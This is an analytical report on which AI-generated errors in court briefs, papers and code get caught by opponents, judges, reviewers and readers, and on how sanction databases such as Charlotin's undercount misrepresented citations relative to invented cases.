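# Which AI errors are caught by opponents, reviewers and readers, and which go unnoticed

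## Kinds of error, kinds of checker, and how an error comes to be caught

AI systems now draft court briefs, research papers, reports and computer code, and many institutions rely on the people who receive this work to catch its errors. Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a brief cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a decision no court ever issued. Anyone who looked up the citation would have found a different case. A more recent brief, in the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, a real 1983 decision, as reversing sanctions (penalties that a court imposes, such as a fine or an order to pay the other side's fees). The 1983 court had affirmed them. A database search would show that *Lewis* exists, but only someone who read the decision would learn that the brief misstated its outcome. Both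 examples come from Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the Fifth Circuit's ruling on the later brief. Elrod, the court's chief judge, adds that AI errors in filings now often consist of false quotations or statements of law attached to real cases, which are harder to recognize than fake cases.

### Five kinds of error

A checker is a person, a software test, another AI model or anything else that could find an error after the author hands over the work. The checker's task depends on the kind of error, and most errors fall into five kinds.

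- Nonexistent source: the work refers to a case, paper or other document that nobody ever published. The check is to look it up. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written legal research reports in Chinese, gives the example of a "Public Data Management Regulation", which has the title of a formal regulation but matches no legal document that the test's lookup could find.
- Misrepresented source: the source is real, but the work misquotes it or cites it for something it does not support. The check is to read it.
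- Faulty reasoning or calculation: the inputs may be fine and the conclusion still wrong. The check is to redo the work, or at least the doubtful step.
- Omission: something that should be in the work is missing, such as a contrary precedent, a control group or a security check. The checker has to know what belongs there.
- Code that fails only under some conditions: a booking program works in every demonstration and sells the same seat twice when two customers click at the same moment. The check is to run the code under those conditions, which means thinking of them first.

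These kinds of error overlap and can be subdivided. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, distinguish a citation to a nonexistent case from one that combines the name of a real case with the volume number of another, though a lookup exposes both. They also divide misrepresentation into a wrong page number, an altered quotation and a claim about the ruling that the ruling does not support. A text search can detect an altered quotation, but checking a claim about the ruling takes legal understanding. A missing permission check in a program is both an omission and an error that appears only under some conditions, in this case when a person without permission tries to gain access.

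Errors later in the list take much more work to check. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, checking whether cited passages exist takes almost no work, while checking judgment-heavy work can take nearly as much as making the judgment. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that a research paper compresses a web of claims, evidence and assumptions into prose, so every reviewer has to rebuild the web before testing it, often by recomputing or rereading. Whatever the author never wrote down is even harder to check, which is one reason omissions go unnoticed.

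### What "hallucination" means

Many writers call AI errors hallucinations, but they disagree about what the word covers. Elrod quotes another judge's definition, that a program hallucinates when it "generates facts that, well, just aren't true". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, want a single definition that covers both false statements about the world and summaries that contradict the documents they summarize. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word only for wrong answers that the model gives without expressing any doubt. They put a wrong answer that comes with "I'm not sure, but maybe" in a separate category.

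The narrow definition is probably better for studying checking, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. The definition covers both invented cases and misreported rulings, but it fits omissions badly, since a model that leaves out a contrary precedent has not stated anything false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training on text teaches a model patterns, but some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model produces a plausible answer of the right kind. They add that most tests reward guessing, because a lucky guess gets full marks and "I don't know" gets none. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a model also sometimes has the correct fact available but follows a more common association instead.

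### The checkers

Checkers differ in what they gain from finding an error, what they can see and what a check costs them.

| Checker | Gain from a find | What they can see | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing lawyer | A weaker case on the other side, sometimes a fee award | The brief, published law, their own client's records | Hours that a client pays for |
| Judge and law clerks | A sounder ruling | Both sides' briefs, the court record, published law | Time away from other cases |
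| Peer reviewer | Little beyond professional duty | The manuscript, often without the data or code | Hours of mostly unpaid work |
| Reader or journalist | Protection from a false claim, or a story | The published work and whatever its authors share | Time, and perhaps a quarrel with the authors |
| Code reviewer | Fewer faults in a program they may have to maintain | The proposed change, the surrounding code, test results | Working out what the change does |
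| Attacker | Money, access or secrets | The running program, sometimes its code | Search time and legal risk |
| AI critic | Whatever its developers reward in training | Whatever its operator supplies | Computing time, plus human time to sort out false alarms |

An AI critic is a model trained or instructed to find faults in another's work. Code reviewers mostly work on pull requests, which are changes to a program that a developer submits for review before anyone merges them. Reading the changed lines takes relatively little work. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer who faces a large change with weak tests has to reconstruct how the program behaves across many files and infer unstated requirements, and accepting the change is far less work than verifying it.

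An opponent is a checker who gains if an error is exposed. The standard example is the opposing lawyer, whose gain can be direct. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a court that ordered the plaintiff's lawyers and their firms to pay the defendant's fees for identifying fabricated citations. But opposing lawyers have reason to check only as far as it helps their client, so one who expects to win the motion anyway has little reason to read every case in the other side's brief. Attackers may search harder than anyone, but they can find many errors and report none, because they profit from using an error and usually lose that profit once the software's owner learns of it.

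Most other checkers bear only a small part of the damage if they miss something, and a simple model shows how much this can matter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If the work contains an error that takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ).

With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds the error 63% of the time and ten minutes 86%, so each further minute adds less to the chance of finding it. Let q be the chance that the work contains an error, R the minutes it takes to deal with an error once found, and c the minutes lost if it goes uncaught. Lijo's formulas imply that checking is worth starting only if c is greater than R + κ/q. For q = 5% and R = 10, c must exceed 110 minutes.

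If an error will waste ten hours of someone's time, a checker who would bear all 600 minutes should look for it. A checker who bears only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on a client or the public, counts it as 60 minutes and is better off, by their own calculation, not looking. Lijo wrote the model for a worker who checks an AI draft before passing it on, but the same calculation applies to someone who receives the draft. Real people also check out of duty, habit or suspicion, which the model leaves out.

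### From an error to a public record

Several things have to happen before an error appears in any public record:

1. Someone other than the author sees the work. If a case settles the week after a brief arrives, perhaps nobody reads the brief.
2. That person checks the part that contains the error.
3. They recognize it as an error.
4. They report it to somebody who can do something about it.
5. An institution acts in public. A court issues a sanction, a journal publishes a retraction (its formal withdrawal of a paper), or a software project announces a fix.

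Sociologists of law have long described a similar attrition between injuries and lawsuits. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) calls the stages naming, blaming and claiming: a person notices a harm, holds someone responsible for it, then asks that party for a remedy. Shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath had not reached the naming stage. According to the paper, most of the attrition happens in the early stages, long before a case reaches court. The same is probably true of errors in documents, because the early stages depend on people who are busy with something else.

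People can easily underestimate how hard it is to check the right part of a work. Suppose a report makes 200 factual claims, two of them false, and a reader verifies 20 at random. The chance of missing both false claims is (180/200) × (179/199), or about 81%. If the report doubles in length and still contains two errors, a reader who checks 20 claims will miss both about 90% of the time. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) makes the general point that a partial check is least informative when a work is largely correct with a few hidden errors. A good AI draft may well be this kind of work.

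Since each step can happen only if the one before it did, the chance that an error reaches the record is a product of conditional chances (the bar means "given that"):

P(record) = P(seen) × P(checked | seen) × P(recognized | checked) × P(reported | recognized) × P(acted on | reported)

The first three factors give the chance that a checker finds the error, and the last two determine whether anyone else hears of it. The following example uses invented numbers for two errors in court briefs.

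| Step | Nonexistent case | Real case, misrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the brief | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| They check that citation | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| They recognize the error | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| They report it | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The court acts in public | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Chance that a checker finds it (first three steps) | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Chance that it reaches the record (all five) | 0.18 | 0.014 |

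Although no number in the right-hand column is tiny, only about one misrepresented case in 74 reaches the record. If lawyers filed 1,000 errors of each kind, the record would show about 180 nonexistent cases and 13 or 14 misrepresented ones. Someone who knew only the record would conclude that nonexistent cases were thirteen times as common, even though lawyers had filed equal numbers of each. More checkers raise the chance that an error is caught, but by less if they all overlook it for the same reason.

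### Caught errors and the catch rate

The catch rate is the share of all errors of one kind that a checker finds, counting the ones that nobody found:

catch rate = errors found ÷ (errors found + errors not found)

A list of caught errors gives only the numerator of that fraction. A hundred caught errors could be nearly all the errors made or only one in a hundred. If the list grows, authors may be making more errors, more people may have started looking for them, or courts and journals may have become more willing to act.

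The list also depends on which public act its compiler counts. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Michigan immigration case in which government lawyers cited *Taylor v. Hott*. The judge looked up the citation, found an unrelated arbitration case there and concluded that AI had probably produced the reference, but imposed no sanction. This error would therefore be missing from a count of sanctions, though it would appear in a count of judicial opinions that mention false citations.

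To calculate a catch rate, someone has to estimate how many errors nobody caught. One way is an audit, a systematic check of a whole body of work or a sample of it, whether or not anyone had complained. Auditors also miss errors, so their total is usually a minimum, and a catch rate based on it is likely to be too high. Another way is to compare checkers who searched the same material independently, because the overlap between their finds can be used to estimate how many errors they all missed.

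The remaining method is to plant errors and count how many the checkers find. Programmers were already doing this in the 1970s. They seeded a program with known bugs and used the share that testers missed to estimate how many real bugs remained. The experimenter knows where every planted error is, and so can calculate exactly what share of them was caught. But if the planted errors are easier to spot than the ones AI systems make, that share will overstate how well the checker catches real errors.

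## What court sanction records count and what they leave out

The best-known collection of caught AI errors comes from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began it in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on hallucinations in legal work. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

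### How an error becomes an entry

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court and tribunal decisions, whether or not they impose a sanction. A decision qualifies if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An allegation by the other side is normally not enough, though Charlotin includes some unconfirmed cases at his discretion.

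So an error is counted only if a judge notices it or hears about it from someone else, writes about it in a decision and connects it with AI, and somebody then finds the decision. Charlotin relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and Robert reports that Charlotin's coverage is strongest for the United States, where court information is easier to get. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a librarian describes a legal database alert for these decisions that stopped working when the database's publisher reworded the warning it attaches to them.

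Many entries involve no penalty. Of 50 consecutive entries dated 4 to 17 November 2025, Charlotin lists no outcome for 21, a warning or admonishment for 13, and an order to explain why the court should not impose a penalty (an "order to show cause") for 4. The outcomes of the other 12 range from an expert witness losing his fee to a lawyer having to pay $28,000 in fines and costs. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database's download in October 2026 and found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers carried a professional sanction.

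### Misuse that leaves no record

The fullest account of what such lists omit comes from Australia. For UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), researchers searched the official records of ten countries from January 2023 to September 2025 and found 520 proceedings. They counted any proceeding whose official record mentions suspected or confirmed use of generative AI to prepare a party's material, including harmless use. They give six reasons why AI use may never appear in such a record:

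- The court detects the problem early and the party corrects it, so the final decision does not mention it.
- Court staff, a judge or an opponent raises it, and the parties resolve it before the hearing.
- The AI use caused no trouble or made no difference to the outcome, so the judge leaves it out of the reasons.
- Nobody notices.
- The court does not publish the decision.
- The court removes the matter from the published decision and handles it in another way.

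Only one of these is a failure to notice the error. In the first two, a checker caught it, but it doesn't appear in the record. Some errors missing from the record were therefore caught, so nobody can work out a catch rate by comparing the record with a guess at the total number of errors.

The researchers illustrate the last reason with courts that refer a lawyer to a regulator without naming the lawyer. In October 2025 the South Australian Employment Tribunal announced in a press release that it had made such a referral over fake cases. The matter had not appeared in official case records when the researchers wrote. They suspect that case reports understate misuse by lawyers partly for this reason.

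Access to court files also affects the totals. The United States accounted for 319 of the 520 proceedings and Australia for 87. American federal courts let the public read most filings online, so a researcher can find misuse in a brief even if the final opinion never mentions it. Australian filings are often not public, and many courts there publish only selected decisions.

Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found (MPR News, 2025). In November 2026, he told Robert that there were not that many, all things considered. Both could be true, because courts handle so many cases. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software maker Clio, compares about 955 American entries with roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, or about one entry per 41,000 cases. Clio points out that this counts only the errors somebody caught.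 The 40 million also include many cases in which nobody used AI.

### Why fabricated cases dominate

Charlotin also classifies the errors in each filing. The counts below cover the same 50 entries from November 2025 and add up to more than 50 because many filings contained more than one kind of error.

| Kind of error | Entries (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Fabricated material, mostly nonexistent cases | 39 |
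| Misrepresented source | 21 |
| False quotation (one of them only alleged) | 16 |
| Outdated law | 2 |

Larger counts give similar results. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* found fabricated cases or citations in 91% of 342 American entries up to October 2025. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also ranks fabricated citations first and lists misrepresented precedents and false quotations among the other frequent types. The most recent figure comes from Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of whether AI models admit that no suitable precedent is available. Of 2,203 entries in October 2026, 933 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support, the same share as in the 50 entries.

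Court sanction records can't be used to conclude that AI systems invent cases more often than they misreport real ones, because invented cases are easier to prove. A judge can establish with a search that a case does not exist, and the lawyer who cited it has little room to argue. But lawyers can often disagree about whether a real case supports a particular claim.

A nonexistent case is also stronger evidence of AI use than a misstated one, because lawyers were misstating precedents long before chatbots existed. A judge who finds only a misstated precedent may attribute it to carelessness or bold advocacy, and the decision then never qualifies for the database. Courts seem to often infer AI use from the errors. Vaquill AI found that the database lists the AI tool only as "Implied" for 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

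The 50 entries show the same pattern. Of the 21 with a misrepresented source, 16 also had fabricated material, and only 2 had misrepresentation and nothing else. Perhaps judges read the rest of a brief more closely after finding a fake case. Careless filers may also make several kinds of error at once. *Mata v. Avianca* is famous for its invented cases, but the database lists seven misrepresentations of case law for it as well as ten fabrications.

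Fabricated cases make up most of the sanction records at least partly, and quite possibly mostly, because courts can easily prove them. Omissions rarely appear in the records because a brief that leaves out a contrary precedent contains no hallucinated material for a court to find.

### Who gets caught

Most entries involve people without a lawyer. Of the 1,492 American entries in October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 885, or 59%, from self-represented litigants. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks British cases, attributes 64 of his 100 entries to self-represented litigants and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. In the Australian data from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, the self-represented share is 78%.

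These are shares of caught errors. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that his figures do not establish comparative error rates for different groups. Calculating those rates would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each group made. Courts may also check some filings more closely than others. Lee's article opens with a quotation urging "extreme caution" with authorities cited by litigants in person, the British term for people without a lawyer. If judges follow that advice, they will find more errors in those filings even if lawyers make just as many.

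The same difficulty affects the most detailed analysis of the lawyers. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025, and excluded another 160 involving self-represented litigants. She read the court orders to see which side had filed the errors, then looked up the size of each law firm. Some cases involved several firms, so there were 129 firms in all.

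| Firm size | Firms |
|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 |
| Government | 2 |

Solo and small practices thus made up 90% of the total. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 64 cases (56%) and defendants' lawyers in 35 (31%), while the other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy or family cases. Pfefferkorn thinks that heavy caseloads and thin support make small firms more likely to rely on AI without checking it, which is plausible. But small firms also write a large share of all briefs, and without knowing that share, we can't tell whether 90% is disproportionate. Small firms may also get caught more often. A solo lawyer suing a big company will often face a defense team with enough people to check every citation, and has much less time to check the defense's.

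### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Vaquill AI's list of the database's columns includes none for who first noticed each error, and Pfefferkorn combines cases that opposing lawyers raised with cases that courts investigated themselves. A search found no published count of how often opponents or courts noticed the error first. Notes on individual entries sometimes identify who noticed it, but only four of the 50 entries from November 2025 have such a note, far too few to estimate the share that each group caught.

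With that information, and under the right conditions, one could estimate how many errors both checkers missed. Suppose that opponents and judges separately check the same set of briefs. Opponents flag 60 errors (n₁), judges flag 50 (n₂), and 30 errors are on both lists (m). Judges therefore found half of the errors that opponents found. If they also found half of all the errors, their 50 must be half of the total, so the total is 100:

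N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together, the two groups found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so they missed 20. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the two checkers' finds are unrelated. Suppose opponents and judges both look up case names but don't read the cases. If the briefs also contain 200 misrepresented cases that neither group would catch, the counts are still 60, 50 and 30 and the estimate is still 100. But there are actually 300 errors, and the checkers missed 220 of them.

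More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be the two catch rates, and let C be the share of errors that both checkers find minus p₁ × p₂, the share that both would find if their finds were unrelated. Then

estimate = true number / (1 + C / (p₁ × p₂)).

In the example, p₁ is 60/300 and p₂ is 50/300, so p₁ × p₂ is about 0.033. The share of errors found by both checkers is 30/300, or 0.10, so C is about 0.067. The denominator is then 3, so the estimate is a third of the true number. Whenever both checkers tend to find the same easy errors, C is positive and the estimate is too low.

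Real courts would also violate the assumption because judges read what opponents write. If a judge's list includes errors that the opponent pointed out and the judge confirmed, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. If judges instead skip whatever the opponent has already checked, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. To use this method, a court would need a clerk to check some briefs before reading the other side's response.

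### Rising counts and deterrence

Charlotin's database held 149 cases in June 2025. Six months later it held 690, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Demir cites 2,203 entries as of October 2026, of which 1,264 date from that year. The American entries show the growth by year, with totals from Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) and figures for lawyers from Vaquill AI.

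| Year | All US entries (Langham, to 27 July 2026) | US entries involving lawyers (Vaquill AI, to 12 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

Langham concludes that lawyers have not heeded the warnings. The numbers do not establish this, because the count depends on more than how careful people are:

entries = AI-assisted filings × share with an error × chance that an error becomes an entry

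If the number of AI-assisted filings triples and each error becomes twice as likely to be recorded, the count of recorded cases rises sixfold even though people are as careless as before. If sanctions also lead more people to check their filings, and the share with errors halves as a result, the count still triples.

AI use has certainly grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That is one small group, and it gives no idea of how many filings they helped to write. The errors themselves may also have become more numerous for reasons unrelated to care, since newer models put more citations in each document, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

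It is harder to tell whether detection has improved. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because people would then have found many older cases too. They have found very few. Burton's figures imply 43 American entries from before 2025, and Langham's, about nine months later, imply 48. This is good evidence that better searching for decisions did not cause the growth, but much weaker evidence on whether judges and opponents now notice more fake citations. If nobody noticed a fake citation in 2023, no judge wrote about it, so a later search has no decision to find. If judges have since learned to look for fake cases, that would raise the count for 2025 without changing the count for 2023.

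It is also unclear whether penalties have become more likely. Langham describes a crackdown, but in her figures the share of American entries with fines or other monetary sanctions fell from 19% in 2025 (97 of 524) to 9% in 2026 (58 of 668), and the share with disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still waiting for a ruling on sanctions, so the real decline may be smaller. Self-represented litigants made up about 60% of entries in both years, so a change in who was filing does not explain the decline. The sums are also modest for a law firm. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among American entries involving lawyers where the court ordered a payment.

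Some lawyers keep citing invented cases after being caught. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite invented cases again, then cited one at the end of the next sentence. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, one of them in four within 30 days. Sanction records can't show how many other lawyers started checking their citations after being fined or reading about someone else's fine, because checking creates no entry.

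Sanctions may have more influence on what lawyers do once someone finds the error. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers and found that serious consequences were much less common when the lawyer promptly admitted the error. Lawyers who gave misleading explanations or shifted the blame tended to face harsher outcomes. Knowing this gives lawyers a reason to admit errors, although those who admit them quickly may also have made smaller mistakes.

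The count began to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Part of this fall will probably disappear as more decisions are found. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database at 712 decisions. By October 2026 it contained 939 from before 2026, because Charlotin had added more than 200 older decisions. The American count of lawyers' cases for 2025 hardly changed between July and October 2026, which suggests that most late additions are made within several months. If so, the figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are nearly complete, but those for the third and fourth are not.

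Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline. Deterrence could also have contributed, and the counts can't separate the two effects. Errors may not have fallen as much as entries. If the tools now invent fewer cases but misstate real ones as often as before, a larger share of the remaining errors will be misstatements, which courts seldom record.

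## When opposing lawyers check each other's citations

Published counts of AI errors rarely record who noticed an error first, so the evidence on opposing lawyers comes from individual rulings, hearings and letters. Some opponents found invented cases within a week, but others answered briefs full of them without noticing, and a judge found the errors later.

### Which citations an opponent reads

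To answer the other side's brief, a lawyer usually has to read the cases its arguments depend on, and will probably find out if one does not exist. But briefs also cite many cases for points that nobody disputes, such as the standard a court should use to review a decision. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side and Report*, the law professor Eugene Volokh writes that there isn't much reason to track these down. In ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, Thomas Wilkinson, a Philadelphia lawyer on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says he thinks lawyers in the past may have double-checked an opponent's citation only if it seemed questionable or supported more than a routine point.

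That habit works badly against AI errors, because an invented case usually looks as ordinary as a real one. The federal appeals court in Chicago decided one such case, an immigration appeal called *Dec v. Mullin*, in March 2026. The opening brief's section on the standard of review cited two nonexistent cases and included an invented quotation. Hoffee and Berman report in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* that the court gently faulted the opposing lawyers for missing these errors.

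Checking an opponent's citations takes more time than looking them up. The legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis can check all the citations in a brief at once, but Volokh points out that a lawyer still has to examine each error the software reports, confirm that it is more than a typo and write up the result. The client pays for this time unless a court makes the other side pay.

### When a check is worth its cost

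A lawyer who thinks only of the client should check a citation when

q × V > c,

where q is the suspected chance that the citation is false, V is the client's gain if the lawyer exposes it, and c is the cost of the check. (In the earlier model of a worker checking a draft, c stood for the harm from a missed error.) The numbers below are invented. They assume a lawyer who charges $400 an hour and needs 15 minutes to find a case and read the relevant part.

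| | Central citation | Routine citation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected chance that it is false (q) | 2% | 2% |
| Gain from exposing it (V) | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected gain (q × V) | $400 | $20 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $100 | $100 |
| Decision | Check | Skip |

The lawyer suspects both citations equally. Exposing an error in the central one could decide the motion, but exposing one in the routine citation would mostly embarrass the other side. The routine citation would be worth checking only if q were above its c/V, which is 10%.

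Bulk checking lowers c, the cost of checking one citation. If the software covers 40 citations and the lawyer spends half an hour on the results, the total is $200, or $5 per citation, so routine citations are well worth checking. For misrepresented rulings, c stays near $100 because the lawyer still has to read the case.

As lawyers trust citations more, q falls. If they believe that only 3 citations in 1,000 are false, the expected gain from checking a routine one falls to $3, so even a $5 check is no longer worthwhile. They could be right, since AI tools may invent fewer cases as they improve, but if they are wrong, lawyers who have stopped checking would be slow to find out.

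Opponents who check citations only for gain therefore can't be relied on to push the error rate much below c/V. Once they believe that false citations are rarer than that, they stop looking, and careless authors have less to fear. In the example, c/V for routine citations is 10% without the software and 0.5% with it. Real lawyers also check out of professional pride or fear of annoying the judge, so they would keep checking at lower error rates.

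A single find changes the calculation. If a lawyer discovers one invented case and q for the others jumps from 2% to 30%, the expected gain from checking a routine citation rises to $300, although each further find probably adds less to the client's case. A few spot checks can thus expose a brief that is full of errors. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark case in New York, the lawyer at fault argued that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), an article from the New York State Bar Association. Someone who looked up three of the 60 at random would have had a 56% chance of picking at least one of the 14:

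1 − (46/60 × 45/59 × 44/58) ≈ 0.56

If only two of the 60 had been invented, the chance would have been about 10%.

### Errors that opponents caught

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case, the airline's lawyers exposed the errors in 2023 by telling the court that they could not find most of the cases in the other side's brief. The judge demanded copies and later fined the plaintiff's lawyers and their firm $5,000. The best-known case in England is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The council's lawyers could not find five of the cases that the claimant's barrister relied on, and told the claimant's solicitors, who dismissed the concern. The judge ordered the barrister and the solicitors to pay the council £2,000 each.

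In *Flycatcher*, lawyers for another defendant, Top Experience Company, found the errors. Barago reports that they sent Affable's lawyer a detailed list of false citations, asked for a corrected brief, and wrote to the court when nothing happened. NYSBA counts 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. Affable's lawyer then filed more false citations, some in response to the court's demand for an explanation. In February 2026 the court entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a decision on the merits of its defense.

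Large, prestigious firms make these errors too. On 9 April 2026, the American firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing firm, found that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a nonexistent case, according to Legal Cheek (2026). The partner in charge learned of the problem a week after filing. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted in a letter to the judge that its own citation review had missed the errors.

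The letter's schedule has 42 entries, but Boies Schiller may not have found all of the errors, because Sullivan & Cromwell rechecked every filing in the case after the warning. Half of the entries concern documents other than the motion, and Sullivan & Cromwell does not believe that AI caused the errors in those documents. An opponent who finds errors can thus lead the author to check much more than the opponent would have paid to check.

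Opposing lawyers probably catch more errors than appear in published rulings. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court* advises lawyers to tell the other side first and let them correct the brief. Federal rules encourage this by requiring a lawyer who wants sanctions to serve the motion on the other side and allow 21 days for a correction before filing it. Clio describes a bar association president who warned an opposing lawyer about invented citations. The opposing lawyer denied using AI and accused her of bad faith, then refiled the brief a day later. Errors settled this way may never appear in a ruling, so published cases may overstate how often judges notice errors first.

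### What the finder gains

Exposing a false citation can weaken the other side's case. In *Support Community v. MPH International*, a federal court in California let the defendant refile its motion without the invented cases but barred it from replacing them with new authority or argument. The court also awarded fees for the time the plaintiff's lawyer spent on the errors after responding to the original motion.

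Fee awards vary widely. According to Barago, an Oregon appeals court awarded just over $8,000 in *Williams v. Honl* for the cost of answering the faulty brief and the court's order about it. Bloomberg Government reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. The largest sanction up to June 2026 was apparently $95,000, in an Oregon family's dispute over a winery, according to NYSBA.

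An award that repays only the time spent on the successful check does little to encourage checking, because most checks find nothing. Suppose one brief in 50 contains a false citation, and a check costs $200 and always finds it. Fifty checks then cost $10,000 and find one false citation. If the court awards $200 for that check, the clients are still $9,800 out of pocket. Checking pays for itself only if the find is worth at least $10,000, including any award. The largest awards are well above that amount, but nobody can count on receiving one.

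Courts have also refused to award legal fees to parties that asked for them only after others had pointed out the fake citations. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, two defendants pointed out nonexistent cases in the plaintiff's papers, and the court demanded an explanation. A third defendant then asked for fees too. The judge refused because this defendant's reply had not mentioned the fake cases and there was no evidence of how many hours, if any, its lawyer had spent on them.

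### Errors that a judge caught instead

The best-known refusal to award fees to the other side came from the California Court of Appeal in *Noland v. Land* (2025), an employment case usually called *Noland v. Land of the Free*. Of the 23 case quotations in the appellant's opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Her lawyer had edited the brief with ChatGPT and then run it through three other AI models, according to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. The opposing lawyers answered the arguments on their merits and apparently learned of the fabrications only from the court. The judges fined the appellant's lawyer $10,000, payable to the court. They refused to make him pay the other side's fees, partly because its lawyers had not raised the problem and partly because they had submitted no evidence of the fees. Most of the cases in the brief were real, so an opponent who only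 looked up case names would have found just a few of the errors.

The Hennepin County District Court's *Order on Rule 11 Sanctions and Referral to Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board* (2025) records why one lawyer did not check his opponent's citations. In that Minnesota case, *Nuvola v. Wright*, a lawyer used AI to draft a motion and cited several nonexistent cases. Judge Laurie Miller discovered this after the hearing, when she looked up the key cases to see whether she agreed with the lawyers' reading of them. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases. He thought he did not need to because he believed he had the winning argument, and Miller did deny the motion. V in the rule above was therefore small for him.

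In *Landberg v. City of New York*, an injury case, two sets of opposing lawyers missed errors in the plaintiff's brief. At a hearing in May 2026, the judges told the plaintiff's lawyer that at least three cases in the brief appeared to be fictitious and that ten others appeared to misrepresent the law. They asked his opponents why nobody had told them. 404 Media's *Watch These Judges Rip Into Lawyers For Citing Cases That Don't Exist* reports that the landowner's lawyer said he had not noticed that a legal principle in the brief was incorrect, and that he tailored his briefs to specific issues. The city's lawyer had read the brief but focused on a different defense because "it was not our issue".

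When several parties oppose the same brief, each has less reason to check the arguments against someone else, and may assume the others will. The judges had also relied on the opponents. Justice Hector LaSalle said that after seeing the plaintiff's brief, he turned to the landowner's papers, expecting them to mention the problem.

In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), a federal case in the Southern District of Texas, a response to the city's motion to dismiss contained multiple fictitious or inaccurate citations. The judge pointed out that the city could have flagged them in its reply. Bloomberg Government describes what appears to be the same brief, in which the only real case was one that opposing counsel had provided, so looking up almost any other citation would have exposed the problem. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, an age discrimination case in Mississippi,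 a junior lawyer drafted at least ten filings containing hallucinations. Judge Sharion Aycock likewise observed that the defendant could have flagged false material in a reply.

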